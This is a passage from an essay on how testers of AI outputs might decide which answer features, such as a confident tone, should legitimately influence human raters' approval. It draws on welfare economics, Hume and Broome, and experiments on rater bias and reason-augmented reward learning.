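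This would work for some raters. There is a case for discarding the last row if the rater in the table thought the hesitant full solution solved only a quarter of the problem. But if she knew it was complete and still preferred the confident half solution, she processed the information correctly, and the row can't be discarded on this ground.

Bernheim and Rangel find problems with the other grounds they consider. An analyst could ask the person which of her conflicting choices should stand, but her reply is another choice made under its own conditions. Even if experiments show how people revise inconsistent choices, giving the revision priority needs a further justification, and asking her to choose that too starts a regress. An analyst could keep only the choices that are consistent with each other, but any single choice is consistent with itself, so somebody must decide how narrow a group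 of choices may be. If the analyst goes with the majority, the result depends on how the conditions are counted. In the table, the full solution wins by two rows to one, but splitting "same tone" into "both confident" and "both hesitant" would make it three to one without any new evidence. People may also judge best under a rare condition.

In a later paper on his Unified Framework, Bernheim writes that his views have changed considerably, and he describes a circularity similar to the one in the relevance list. Economists often identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, but infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. He addresses this by separating direct judgments, about outcomes people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to those outcomes. Suppose Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears.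 A yellow box contains pears and a red box contains apples, but she picks the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. Her indirect judgment about the boxes is faulty, but nothing is wrong with her direct judgment about fruit. Bernheim argues that the planner should first select the choices that merit deference, excluding those that depend on such misunderstandings, and then apply unanimity to the choices that remain.

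Bernheim also doubts that true preferences exist in the usual sense. He thinks it more likely that people weigh the aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights vary with the context. Even well-informed choices can therefore conflict. If someone values an object at between $3 and $5, depending on the frame, and all of those frames merit deference, he would conclude only that its worth to her lies in that range.

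To apply Bernheim's first step to approval, a tester must assume that better-informed verdicts are better evidence of what a rater values. The tester could not use this step to discard the approval of someone who knew that a confident answer was wrong and liked it anyway.

### When each person sees only one wording

Unanimity requires the same person's choices under several frames, and developers often have only one rating from each rater. Goldin and Reck's method works with a single choice per person, although its conclusions concern groups rather than individuals. Suppose we show the same answer to two large random groups and ask for approval in two different wordings. Under wording A 50% approve, and under wording B 80% do. If wording B pushes everybody it affects towards approval, the shares must be these:

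| Response to wording A | Response to wording B | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 50% |
| Reject | Approve | 30% |
| Reject | Reject | 20% |
| Approve | Reject | 0% |

The consistent raters, who would respond the same way to both wordings, make up 70% of all raters, and 50/70 of them, or about 71%, approve. In general, if the approval rates are Y(0) under the less favourable wording and Y(1) under the more favourable one, the share of consistent raters who approve is Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)). This can be calculated without identifying which raters are consistent. Pooling the two groups would give an approval rate of 65%, because an even mix of wordings pulls the result towards 50%.

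The 71% depends on four assumptions:

- The wording makes no difference to whether raters really favour the answer. This is the entry in the relevance list.
- Which wording a rater sees is unrelated to how she would respond, which random assignment ensures.
- Raters who would respond the same way to both wordings are expressing what they really favour.
- The wording moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

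For all raters together, the same assumptions give only a range, from 50% if none of the 30% who depend on the wording really favour the answer to 80% if all of them do. Extending the 71% to everyone requires a fifth assumption, that whether raters are swayed by the wording is unrelated to whether they favour the answer. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many settings. For instance, people with more at stake may take more care, and the stakes may be higher on one side than the other. In their data on a workplace pension plan, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to enrol, so counting only the consistent employees would understate support for enrolment.

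One remedy is to find something that makes raters less susceptible to the wording without changing what they favour. Suppose that with more time to think, 55% approve under wording A and 75% under wording B. Consistent raters now make up 80% of the total, with 55% approving under both wordings and 25% rejecting under both. The extra time has made another 10% of raters consistent, and they split evenly. Their 50% approval rate is well below 71%, which suggests that the earlier figure overstates approval among the rest. If the remaining 20% also split evenly, the true approval rate among all raters is 65%.

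The range is much wider if we don't assume that all raters move in the same direction. Up to 20% of raters might approve under wording A and reject under wording B. In that extreme case, 30% always approve, nobody always rejects and 70% depend on the wording, so true approval could be from 30% to 100%. A majority might therefore not really favour the answer, even though at least half of the raters approve under each wording.

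The assumption about consistent raters is the hardest to defend for AI outputs. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that it fails when a bias is present under every frame they observe. If both groups read the answer in the same confident tone, a rater swayed by that tone may approve under both wordings, and the method counts her among those who really favour the answer. This readmits the influence of tone, because nobody varied it. The assumption about wording can fail too. If wording B mentioned that an expert had checked the answer, the 30% who changed their response may have had a good reason, and 50% and 80% would be correct figures for two different questions.

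### Frames that matter, and frames with weights

Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, object that people partly create their own frames. For example, people set themselves deadlines to overcome procrastination, and their aspirations adapt to what they do. Dalton and Ghosal therefore define preferences over pairs of an action and a frame, and let the action change the frame. When the frame is fixed, their ranking matches P* wherever both rank the options, but the two can conflict when actions shape the frame.

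Suppose a user can get blunt or flattering comments on her essays, and she comes to expect whichever kind she has been choosing. When she expects blunt comments, flattery is worth 4 to her and bluntness 3. When she expects flattery, flattery is worth 2 and bluntness 1. She picks flattery either way, so flattery ranks above bluntness under P*. But a habit of choosing flattery leaves her with 2, while a habit of choosing bluntness would give her 3.

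Her choices cannot reveal this loss, because she always chooses with her current expectations in place. Bernheim (2008) points out more generally, in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, that choices alone cannot identify well-being if it may depend on features of the decision itself. For example, somebody might always divide a prize fairly to avoid guilt, yet be happier if another person imposed an unfair division in her favour. He therefore defends defining welfare by choice. That answers Dalton and Ghosal only for those who accept this standard. Salant and Rubinstein do not, because they regard equating choice with well-being as a strong assumption.

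Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, object that Bernheim and Rangel rely on the irrelevance of frames without defining it formally. They argue that this is difficult to do without a "normative preference", an account of what the person should choose. They also repeat a warning from Masatlioglu and colleagues about limited attention. A rater who only ever notices one of two answers will choose it every time, even if she would prefer the other.

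Naik and Reck mainly object that P* gives no guidance when frames conflict. They assume that one frame reveals what the person should choose but that the planner doesn't know which, so they let the planner weight the candidates. Suppose the half solution is worth the same to a rater in two frames, while the full solution is worth 10 points more than that in one frame and 4 points less in the other. With equal weights, the full solution comes out 3 points ahead. If the planner considers any weight from 20% to 80% plausible and judges each option by its worst case, the full solution comes out 1.2 points behind. These methods always produce an answer, but the weights are opinions about the relevance list expressed as numbers, and the points have to be comparable across frames, a problem Naik and Reck do not claim to have solved.

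Unanimity avoids both requirements. A tester can name the disputed features, treat them all as frames and keep only the rankings that hold in every combination. Those rankings hold whichever of the disputed features belong on the list. However, many pairs stay unranked, and their number rises quickly with the number of disputes. With three disputed yes-or-no features, each answer has 8 versions, so comparing two answers takes 64 choices, and a single reversal leaves the pair unranked. A rater who preferred the same answer in all 64 comparisons, but had a 2% chance of slipping on each one, would complete the set without a reversal only about 27% of the time.

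## Philosophical arguments: deriving the list from a theory of good reasons

A tester who wants to rank the pairs that unanimity leaves open has to decide whether a disputed feature, such as tone, is a good reason to approve of an answer. Some philosophical theories of good reasons seem to imply a relevance list. One of the most direct attempts to derive one is in Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), where a judgment about reasons determines which options count as different.

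### When two options are really one

Most theories of rational choice require preferences to be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out a defence that Maurice could offer. Staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if the alternative was Rome. On this view, staying at home is two different outcomes, depending on the alternative. Maurice can then consistently rank home-instead-of-Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and home-instead-of-mountaineering last.

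Anybody could use this reasonable-sounding defence. If we label every option with the alternative offered beside it, no option appears in more than one choice, so no cycle can form and no preferences can violate transitivity. Broome calls this the emptiness problem, and it arises from the same extreme that Bernheim and Rangel warn against.

Broome's remedy is to treat outcomes as distinct if some difference between them would rationally justify a preference, and as the same outcome otherwise. If looking like a coward is no reason to prefer anything, then staying at home is a single outcome and Maurice is inconsistent. Broome also offers a version that counts staying at home as two outcomes but requires Maurice to be indifferent between them unless the difference makes a preference rational.

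Consider the rater from the earlier example, who approves a confident wrong answer but rejects a hesitant wrong one. Under Broome's rule, she has given opposite verdicts on the same thing only if tone cannot make it rational to prefer one wrong answer to another. If it can, she has judged two different things. So a consistency check, which looks purely formal, cannot begin until somebody has decided whether tone is a good reason, and that is the disputed entry in the relevance list. Broome's rule defines precisely what the entry means, but a tester has to decide on the entry before applying the rule.

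One way out of the circularity would be to let each person's own concerns decide which features count. Broome argues against Humeans, who follow the philosopher David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational on its own. His essay *Can a Humean be moderate?*, reprinted in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), distinguishes extreme Humeans, who hold only this, from moderate ones, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. He argues that the moderate position cannot be sustained. If moderate Humeans let people distinguish outcomes however they like, no pattern of choices is irrational. If they restrict those distinctions, they treat a single preference as irrational, which Humeans rule out.

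Mamou replies that decision theory starts from a description of the choice that already contains everything relevant to the person, and provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. A moderate Humean can therefore demand consistency once the description is fixed. This may well be an adequate defense of the moderate Humean position, but it doesn't help the tester, who was looking for that description.

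The philosopher James Dreier, whose proposal Mamou also discusses, would ask Maurice whether he cares how mountaineering compares with staying at home in particular. If he does, his preferences are rational, but if he simply never noticed the cycle, they are not. A tester could likewise ask the rater whether she cares about tone. She would pass if she sincerely values a confident manner and fail if it sways her against her own standards. That test is coherent, but it measures only whether a rater lives up to her standards, not whether they are good. Mamou also gives a practical warning using the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice because visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Questions about cowardice and mountains would miss her reason, so the tester needs to know which features to ask about.

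### Hume's true judges

Another approach is to describe the people who are fit to judge, instead of listing features. If we could do this, their approval would show which features count.

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) takes this approach to art. Hume accepts that beauty exists only in the mind of the person contemplating an object, but he also thinks that ranking the poet John Ogilby with Milton is as absurd as thinking a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He reconciles the two claims by appealing to critics with five traits: good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Their joint verdict is the standard of taste. For chatbots, a feature would belong in R, the set of reason-relevant features, if it affects the approval of such judges.

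Hume says that telling these critics from pretenders is a question of fact, open to argument like other questions of fact. Commentators have often accused him of circular reasoning, because good art is whatever good critics approve and good critics seem to be those who approve good art. Kivy (1967), in *Hume's Standard of Taste*, finds the charge fair for two of the five traits. Practice means frequent contemplation of beauty, and comparison means setting degrees of excellence side by side, so nobody can check for either without already recognising beauty. The other three traits avoid the circle because people can observe them outside criticism. Good sense and fairness are recognisable in someone who has never reviewed a poem. For delicacy, Kivy relies on an earlier essay in which Hume connects delicate taste with delicate passions, which a tester could observe in a person's reactions to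 ordinary events.

Practice seems easier to define without circularity than Kivy allows, because a tester can count how many maths answers a rater has marked without knowing which were good. Kivy's argument that delicacy avoids the circularity is less convincing. It relies on a connection between passions and taste, which is an empirical claim (Hume supports it with a generalisation about women), and confirming it would require some other way of recognising delicate taste.

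Hume has a better test for delicacy, in a story he borrows from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. A tester can copy this by planting a small error in a long answer and seeing which raters find it, without needing an opinion about which answers deserve approval. However, the key proves only that the kinsmen tasted something real, not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. Similarly, a rater with perfect delicacy would notice both the planted error and the answer's confident tone, but noticing them does not determine which should affect her approval.

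Kivy also thinks that Hume avoids the circle but starts a regress. Suppose Smith defends a poem by citing a critic who liked it, and Jones replies that the critic lacks good sense. "Good sense" both describes and praises a person, so the dispute about the poem has become a dispute about the critic, which needs a further standard to settle. The same can happen when a tester selects raters. If she excludes those who like confident wrong answers for lacking good sense, she has already classified tone as a frame.

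### Calm and fully informed

A description that avoids words of praise would stop the regress. *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (Firth, 1952) attempts one for ethics. On this account, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture them all vividly. He has no personal stake and no passions that favour one party, and he is consistent and otherwise normal. The restriction to non-ethical facts is important because an observer who also knew which acts were right would approve of the right ones by definition.

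Mark Johnston, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), and Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), identify a difficulty for accounts of this sort. Adapted to the relevance list, the account would be:

A feature belongs in R if and only if it would affect the approval of raters in conditions K.

If we specify the conditions K in independent terms, such as hours of sleep or knowledge of the facts, the claim has content, but raters in K may approve of the wrong things. Defining K as "whatever it takes to judge correctly" rules that out but makes the claim trivially true. It also makes the claim unusable, because we can't tell whether a rater is in K without knowing which judgments are correct. Johnston excludes "whatever it takes" clauses from his definition of the concepts that such accounts explain. Wright adds an independence requirement, under which whether K holds must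 not depend on the facts being judged.

"Calm and fully informed" is a popular choice for K. Broome describes a version that attracts economists, in which one thing is better for a person than another if she would prefer it in ideal conditions. These conditions include being well informed and, for most people who hold the view, being rational. To show why information matters, he says that he brushes his teeth thoroughly because he thinks it is good for them, but his dentist has begun to hint that it wears them out.

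What the condition implies for the rater who approves of a confident wrong answer depends on why she approved and on what "informed" covers.

| What she is informed of | Why she approved | Her verdict once informed | Resulting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | She took it to be correct | Rejects | Correctness counts, tone does not |
| Whether the answer is correct | She likes a confident manner | Still approves | Both count |
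| Also whether tone is a good reason | Either | Depends on what we tell her about tone | The list we started with |

In the first row, the condition succeeds because it corrects a mistake without assuming anything about tone. In the second row, the condition has content but certifies an approval that many people would call wrong. Extending "informed" to cover tone removes that result, but only by giving her the answer, as in the third row.

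Requiring raters to be calm and fully informed can also make them worse judges. A fully informed rater already knows how to solve a quadratic equation, so the patient explanation that a beginner needs may bore her. We could ask her what she would recommend for the beginner, but her answer will depend on what she thinks makes an explanation good, and being calm and informed does not guarantee that she is right about that. A calm rater may also misjudge jokes and letters of condolence, because judging them may require feeling amused or moved. Hume, who wants his critics to have "a perfect serenity of mind", also says that a critic of a speech must put himself in the position of its audience.

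Broome gives an example in which informed and rational people all favour the worse option. A river is about to flood one side of a valley, which will ruin the farmers there and enrich those on the other side, who will have lost their competitors. Flood defences would leave everyone modestly prosperous. Each farmer optimistically thinks the river will probably spare her side, so all of them oppose the defences. Broome stipulates that they have considered all the available information and that building the defences is better. If they were told which side will flood, they would disagree, since the farmers in danger would change their minds and the others would have no reason to.

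Firth's observer, who owns no farm, might judge this case correctly. That suggests improving K by adding a condition whenever the existing ones give a bad result. But to recognise a bad result, we need a verdict that does not come from K. Almost everyone has one in the valley case, because the description makes it obvious that the defences are better, but people disagree about the verdict on tone.

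### Reasons to approve that have nothing to do with merit

So far, a feature has counted as reason-relevant if it is a good reason to approve or disapprove of an output. Suppose an answer ends with a credible threat to publish the rater's private messages unless she approves of it. The threat is a feature of the output, and it gives her a good reason to approve. It therefore belongs in R under this definition, and a rater who ignored it would fail the test.

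Some theories hold that a thing has merit if people have reason to respond to it favourably. These theories face what philosophers call the wrong-kind-of-reason problem, because some reasons for or against a response have no bearing on merit. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), argue that even if it is wrong to be amused by an offensive joke, it does not follow that the joke isn't funny. In *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen consider a demon who will punish people unless they admire him. The threat gives them a strong reason to admire him, but he is not admirable. The obvious correction is to count only the reasons that bear on merit, but then the theory explains merit in terms of merit.

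One reply is that a threat gives someone a reason to perform an act, such as pressing the approve button, or to wish they approved, but no reason to judge the answer favourably. This works fairly well for the threatened rater, because approval here means a favourable judgment, which the button only records. It is harder to apply to the demon, who demands admiration itself, and philosophers disagree about whether his threat is a reason to admire him or only a reason to try.

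Another reply counts only reasons that the object provides and excludes the benefits of having the attitude. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this distinction is too easy to get around, because the demon's disposition to punish people who don't admire him is a fact about him. We could also require people to admire the demon for the same feature that gives them their reason, but he can demand admiration for his determination to punish.

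A tester who only wants to exclude threats and bribes could use a rougher filter and imagine that nobody will learn of the approval and nothing will follow from it. Threats and bribes would then give the rater no reason to approve. The filter makes no difference in the two-feature example, because a confident tone pleases the rater just as much when her approval has no consequences. It may also exclude too much. Some raters might favour a cautious answer because they want future chatbots to be cautious, and whether that is a reason of the wrong kind depends on what we want approval for.

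### Accounts that accept the circle

David Wiggins, in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987), thinks that philosophers have worried too much about circularity. He holds that something is good if it makes approval appropriate. He agrees that this is circular, since we cannot say when approval is appropriate without using ideas of value. But he offers it as an elucidation rather than a definition, and a circular elucidation can be true and informative. For example, people explain redness by how red things look, and what is funny by amusement. Someone who already partly understands either concept learns how it is connected with a human response.

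On Wiggins's account, a rater's approval of confident answers doesn't establish that confidence is a merit, because the approval must also be appropriate. The account also gives people a reason to keep looking at the answers themselves. Wiggins describes properties and responses that develop together, as people learn to draw finer distinctions and argue about them. Raters might learn to distinguish confidence that the evidence supports from bluster, then approve of the first and dislike the second, replacing one crude feature with two better ones.

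A rater who has never felt any difference between confidence and bluster could accept Wiggins's formula and keep "confident tone" in R, since the formula permits the list with or without it. A tester needs to know which answers contain bluster before she can vary it, and she depends on people who have already learned the distinction to identify them.

A second defence of circular reasoning is mutual adjustment. Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), describes how people justify rules of inference. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applies the same idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and calls the point at which principles and particular judgments fit together reflective equilibrium. Hume recommends something similar for a bad critic,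 who should be shown a principle, then examples in which he already feels its force, and then that it also applies to the work in dispute.

This method can help the rater reach a better list without anyone telling her which list is right. She might believe that a doctor who confidently states the wrong dose does worse than one who states it hesitantly. That belief conflicts with her approval of confident wrong answers, so she has to give up one or explain why the cases differ. If she keeps the belief about doctors and generalises it, her list will count confidence as a merit in a correct answer and a fault in a wrong one.

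Mutual adjustment also weakens the objection that the tester must already know which approvals are correct, because she might need to know only some of them. She can fit the list to twenty answers that everyone agrees on, then apply it to answers they disagree about. Scientists similarly fit theories to some observations and then rely on those theories to correct others.

A confident tone can still get back onto the list. If it has influenced everyone's verdicts on the twenty clear cases, the list fitted to those verdicts will reflect that influence. Rawls tries to improve the starting judgments by excluding those that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the outcome. His filter is itself a short relevance list for judgments, and it does not mention tone. A second rater could begin with the same four verdicts, see nothing especially bad about the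 confident doctor, and settle on a list that counts confidence in favour of every answer. Her principles and judgments would fit together too. An outsider can ask both raters to consider more cases, but the method does not guarantee that they will converge.

### Rules that rival theories share, and where they part

A tester can try to avoid these disputes by using only rules common to every serious theory. The rater must have read the whole answer and be able to report what it says. She must have nothing to gain from her verdict, and the verdict must not change when two answers swap places on the screen. For a maths answer, nearly everyone would add that correctness counts in its favour. Under these rules, position is a frame and correctness is a reason, but tone remains unclassified.

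In the two-feature example, an answer comes in four versions, so there are 16 possible patterns of approval and rejection. Even a list this thin rules out some of them if we require that correctness never lowers approval and raises it at least once, with no condition on tone.

| List | Patterns that pass, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Correctness in favour, tone a frame | 1: approve exactly the correct answers |
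| Both in favour | 2: approve if either is present, or only if both are |
| Correctness in favour, tone unclassified | 5: the three above, and two that favour hesitation instead of confidence |

The thin list excludes 11 patterns, including judging by tone alone. Anyone who would pass under either of the fuller lists also passes under this one, so supporters of both can agree that a rater who fails it has really failed. The drawback is that our rater passes, even though she approves of wrong answers whenever they sound confident.

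The table also shows that no pattern passes under both of the fuller lists, because one requires a rater to ignore tone in every case and the other requires her to respond to it in at least one. The tester therefore cannot satisfy both sides by finding an exceptionally good rater.

People also sometimes agree only on words. Hume observes that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation, but mostly because the words already express praise or blame. When critics discuss particular works, they turn out to have meant different things by those words. A list that counts "clarity" and "helpfulness" in an output's favour could likewise win unanimous support, though its supporters might disagree about whether a confident answer is clearer than a hesitant one. A tester cannot vary a feature until the supporters agree on what it is.

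Hume thinks good judges can differ on some matters without either being mistaken, and that no standard can then correct them. In one of his examples, which is close to a common dispute about chatbots, one reader loves conciseness while another enjoys a copious style. If he is right, a theory of good judgment cannot produce a list that classifies length the same way for every reader, at least where the longer answer adds only style.

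Firth's theory makes no such allowance, because it concerns how *any* ideal observer would react. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that the theory can account for genuine moral disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether tone matters could both be making claims about the same ideal reaction, so at most one of them would be right. But if two observers with all of Firth's traits would react differently, neither reaction is shared by all ideal observers, and the theory adds nothing to the list.

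Somebody also has to decide which disagreements are blameless. Hume excuses ancient poets for their old-fashioned manners, but not for describing vicious conduct without condemning it, which he calls a real deformity in the work. He says the same of religious bigotry in two French tragedies, *Polyeucte* and *Athalie*, whose zealous speeches drew great applause in Paris. He bases this distinction on his own moral standard, and says that a person confident of such a standard is right not to bend it for any writer. A Paris theatregoer who admired that zeal could be attentive, practised and consistent. She would still have no reason to list it as a fault unless she already accepted the part of Hume's morality that condemns it.

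## Experiments on people: whether raters can supply the list

No theory settles to everyone's satisfaction whether a feature such as tone should count, so a tester might let the raters decide. She could list the features that influence most raters' verdicts, the features raters say should matter, or the features they still endorse after seeing what their verdicts imply. These lists can differ even for one person. A rater may approve of confident answers, say that only accuracy matters, and then decide, on seeing the conflict, that confidence matters too.

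### What moves most raters

Combining many raters' judgments removes influences that vary from person to person. If some raters dislike bullet points and others love them, their preferences roughly cancel out. But an influence that pushes everyone the same way does not cancel, and a majority vote can magnify it. If 100 raters judge an answer independently and its tone shifts each rater's chance of approving it in the same direction, the chance that a majority approves can shift by more.

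| Each rater's chance of approving | Chance that a majority of the 100 approves |
|---|---|
| 70% (confident tone) | above 99.9% |
| 60% (plain tone, if tone has a small effect) | about 97% |
| 40% (plain tone, if tone has a large effect) | about 2% |

If the plain tone lowers each rater's chance of approving from 70% to 40%, the majority verdict almost certainly reverses. If it lowers the chance only to 60%, the verdict hardly changes. A list of the features that flip majorities would therefore include tone in the first case and omit it in the second, although tone affects individual raters in both. Adding raters would only increase this contrast.

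A tester could avoid the distortions of voting by estimating how much each feature changes the average score. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did something close to this. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, most of them by language models, from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, and a regression estimated how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a relevance list based on these weights would rank answering at all above being right. The rarest errors, which appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, got no weight. Hosking and colleagues would expect harmful content to lower scores in general, but the sample contained too little of it to show an effect, so a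 list drawn up this way covers only the features that varied enough in the sample.

Even judgments about errors depended on tone. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. They then checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more in assertive outputs. By the researchers' count, the hesitant outputs had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought they had more.

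Carelessness does not seem to explain why assertive text misleads annotators. In the first experiment, which used a similar set-up, they passed more than 97% of the attention checks. They also agreed well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But high agreement doesn't show that they were right, because people misled by the same tone will agree with one another.

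The experiment has two weaknesses. It uses the authors' own annotations as the standard, which they do not claim are strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than tone, since hesitant outputs tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals also rose from 3.5% to 24%, but the main results exclude them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) varied the expression of doubt more directly. They had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked at the data that developers train on and found that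 raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

These researchers didn't need a relevance list to show that tone misleads people about facts, because a claim is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. For merits such as tact, there is no comparable record to check the raters against.

### What raters say matters

People often don't know what influenced their judgments, so asking raters for their reasons doesn't reliably avoid the problem. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known evidence in two papers in 1977. In *The Halo Effect*, students watched a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version gave better ratings to his appearance, his mannerisms and even his accent. Most denied that their general opinion of him had affected these ratings. Those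 who saw the cold version tended to think instead that his irritating accent and mannerisms had lowered their general opinion of him.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* describes shoppers who compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

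Hosking and colleagues found what looks like a halo effect in judgments of AI outputs. They sometimes showed annotators a response that a model had written to a different request. The mismatch makes a response irrelevant, but no less factual or consistent with itself. Annotators still marked these responses as having more factual errors and contradictions, so a rater who calls an answer inaccurate may mean only that she disliked it.

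In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had set their subjects an unfair task. Each shopper saw only one arrangement of stockings, so she could not observe an effect that appears only in a comparison of many shoppers. A rater who sees the same answer in two tones has a better chance of noticing how tone affects her judgment.

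Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for their reasons often supply a plausible cause from theories their culture shares. Outsiders who had only heard about a situation tended to guess the same reasons that people in it gave. This is a limited problem for a relevance list, because stated reasons can be decent evidence of what a rater thinks should have influenced her even when they are poor evidence of what did. A shopper who says she chose her stockings for the knit is wrong about what influenced her, but she has revealed what she thinks makes stockings good.

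ReCouPLe is a method that trains reward models for robots on stated reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) motivate it with the example of a robot arm that has to pick a box big enough for toys. If the annotator always sees a large red box and a small blue one, and always prefers the large red one, the reward model may learn to favour red. Adding the reason "because it is larger" identifies size as the difference that matters.

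ReCouPLe represents each recorded movement of the robot as a vector φ, and a language model turns the reason into another vector ψ. The part of φ that lies along ψ is

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ,

and the remainder is φ⊥ = φ − φ∥. Training requires the score from φ∥ to account for the annotator's preference. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the scores from φ⊥ to be equal for the two movements under comparison, so that nothing outside the stated reason explains the choice.

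Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulator with two cubes, where the right choice was always the larger one. During training, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when the robot had to place it. The test swapped the colours. On the picking task, the stricter version of ReCouPLe ranked 82% of the pairs correctly, compared with 54% for a standard reward model, 60% for one trained on both tasks without reasons, and 62% for a simpler method that used the reasons. The looser version of ReCouPLe reached only 63%, so the result depends heavily on how a model uses the reasons. With reasons for just a quarter of the comparisons, the stricter version still ranked 78% correctly.

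No person supplied any of these reasons. The preferences followed the rule "choose the larger cube", and each came with the reason that the cube was larger. In a second set of tasks, a program drew the reasons from the components of the simulator's reward, favouring those that had contributed most to the preference. The results show what a model can do with correct reasons, but not whether raters can provide them. Hwang and colleagues list their assumption that reasons are available and reliable as a limitation.

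Suppose raters prefer confident wrong answers and sincerely write "more accurate" beside them. ReCouPLe would take the direction for "accurate" from the language model, but it would learn from the raters' choices to place confident answers far along that direction. Tone would then affect the scores even though no rater had named it. The cube tasks avoided this problem because the same reason accompanied a red cube in one task and a blue one in another. To do the same for tone, a developer would need many comparisons in which raters call the hesitant answer more accurate, and these will be scarce if tone misleads most raters.

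### What raters endorse on reflection

Raters might do better if they could compare what they say with what they do. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a three-stage experiment in which 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, could make this comparison for choices between lotteries.

The subjects first considered six rules from the theory of rational choice. One was transitivity. Another was that somebody who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. Colourful diagrams presented the rules without naming the lotteries. A subject who adopted a rule agreed that it would determine some of her choices, which could affect how much money she took home. Next, the subjects made 33 choices in which earlier research had shown that people were likely to break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they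 had adopted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

About 85% of the subjects adopted any given rule. They might have been trying to please the experimenters, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Only about 11% adopted these. But people who had adopted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not adopted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

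When subjects saw that their choices conflicted with the rule, they changed the choices to fit it in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices in the 47% as mistakes by the subjects' own standards. They assume that the revised choices better reflect what people want because the subjects had more information when they made them.

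A tester could adapt this design to tone by offering raters the rule "two answers that differ only in tone get the same verdict", along with a rival rule that the more confident answer gets the better verdict. The rater from the earlier example, who approves of wrong answers if they sound confident, might adopt the first rule and then see that her verdicts broke it. If she changed her verdicts, tone would count as a frame, at least for her. If she dropped the rule, that would be some evidence that she regards tone as a reason. If she kept both the rule and her verdicts, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did in more than a third of cases, the entry for tone would stay blank.

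This is the most promising of the three ways to use raters, because a rater can think about the rule without confident prose in front of her. It also produces an entry that conflicts with her first verdicts, which a list based on those verdicts could not contain. But the tester has to propose the rules, so raters never consider features the tester overlooks. A rater could also accept the rule but deny that it applies, because she thinks the confident answer is also clearer.

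It is also uncertain how often people recognise their mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new preregistered experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an option. They confirmed that people want to follow the six rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of them, transitivity and the rule about removing an option. They suggest that the other four may be too complex for people to see a violation even when someone points it out. "Ignore tone" is simple to state, but to spot a violation, the rater has to see that two answers have the same content, which can be hard with long answers.

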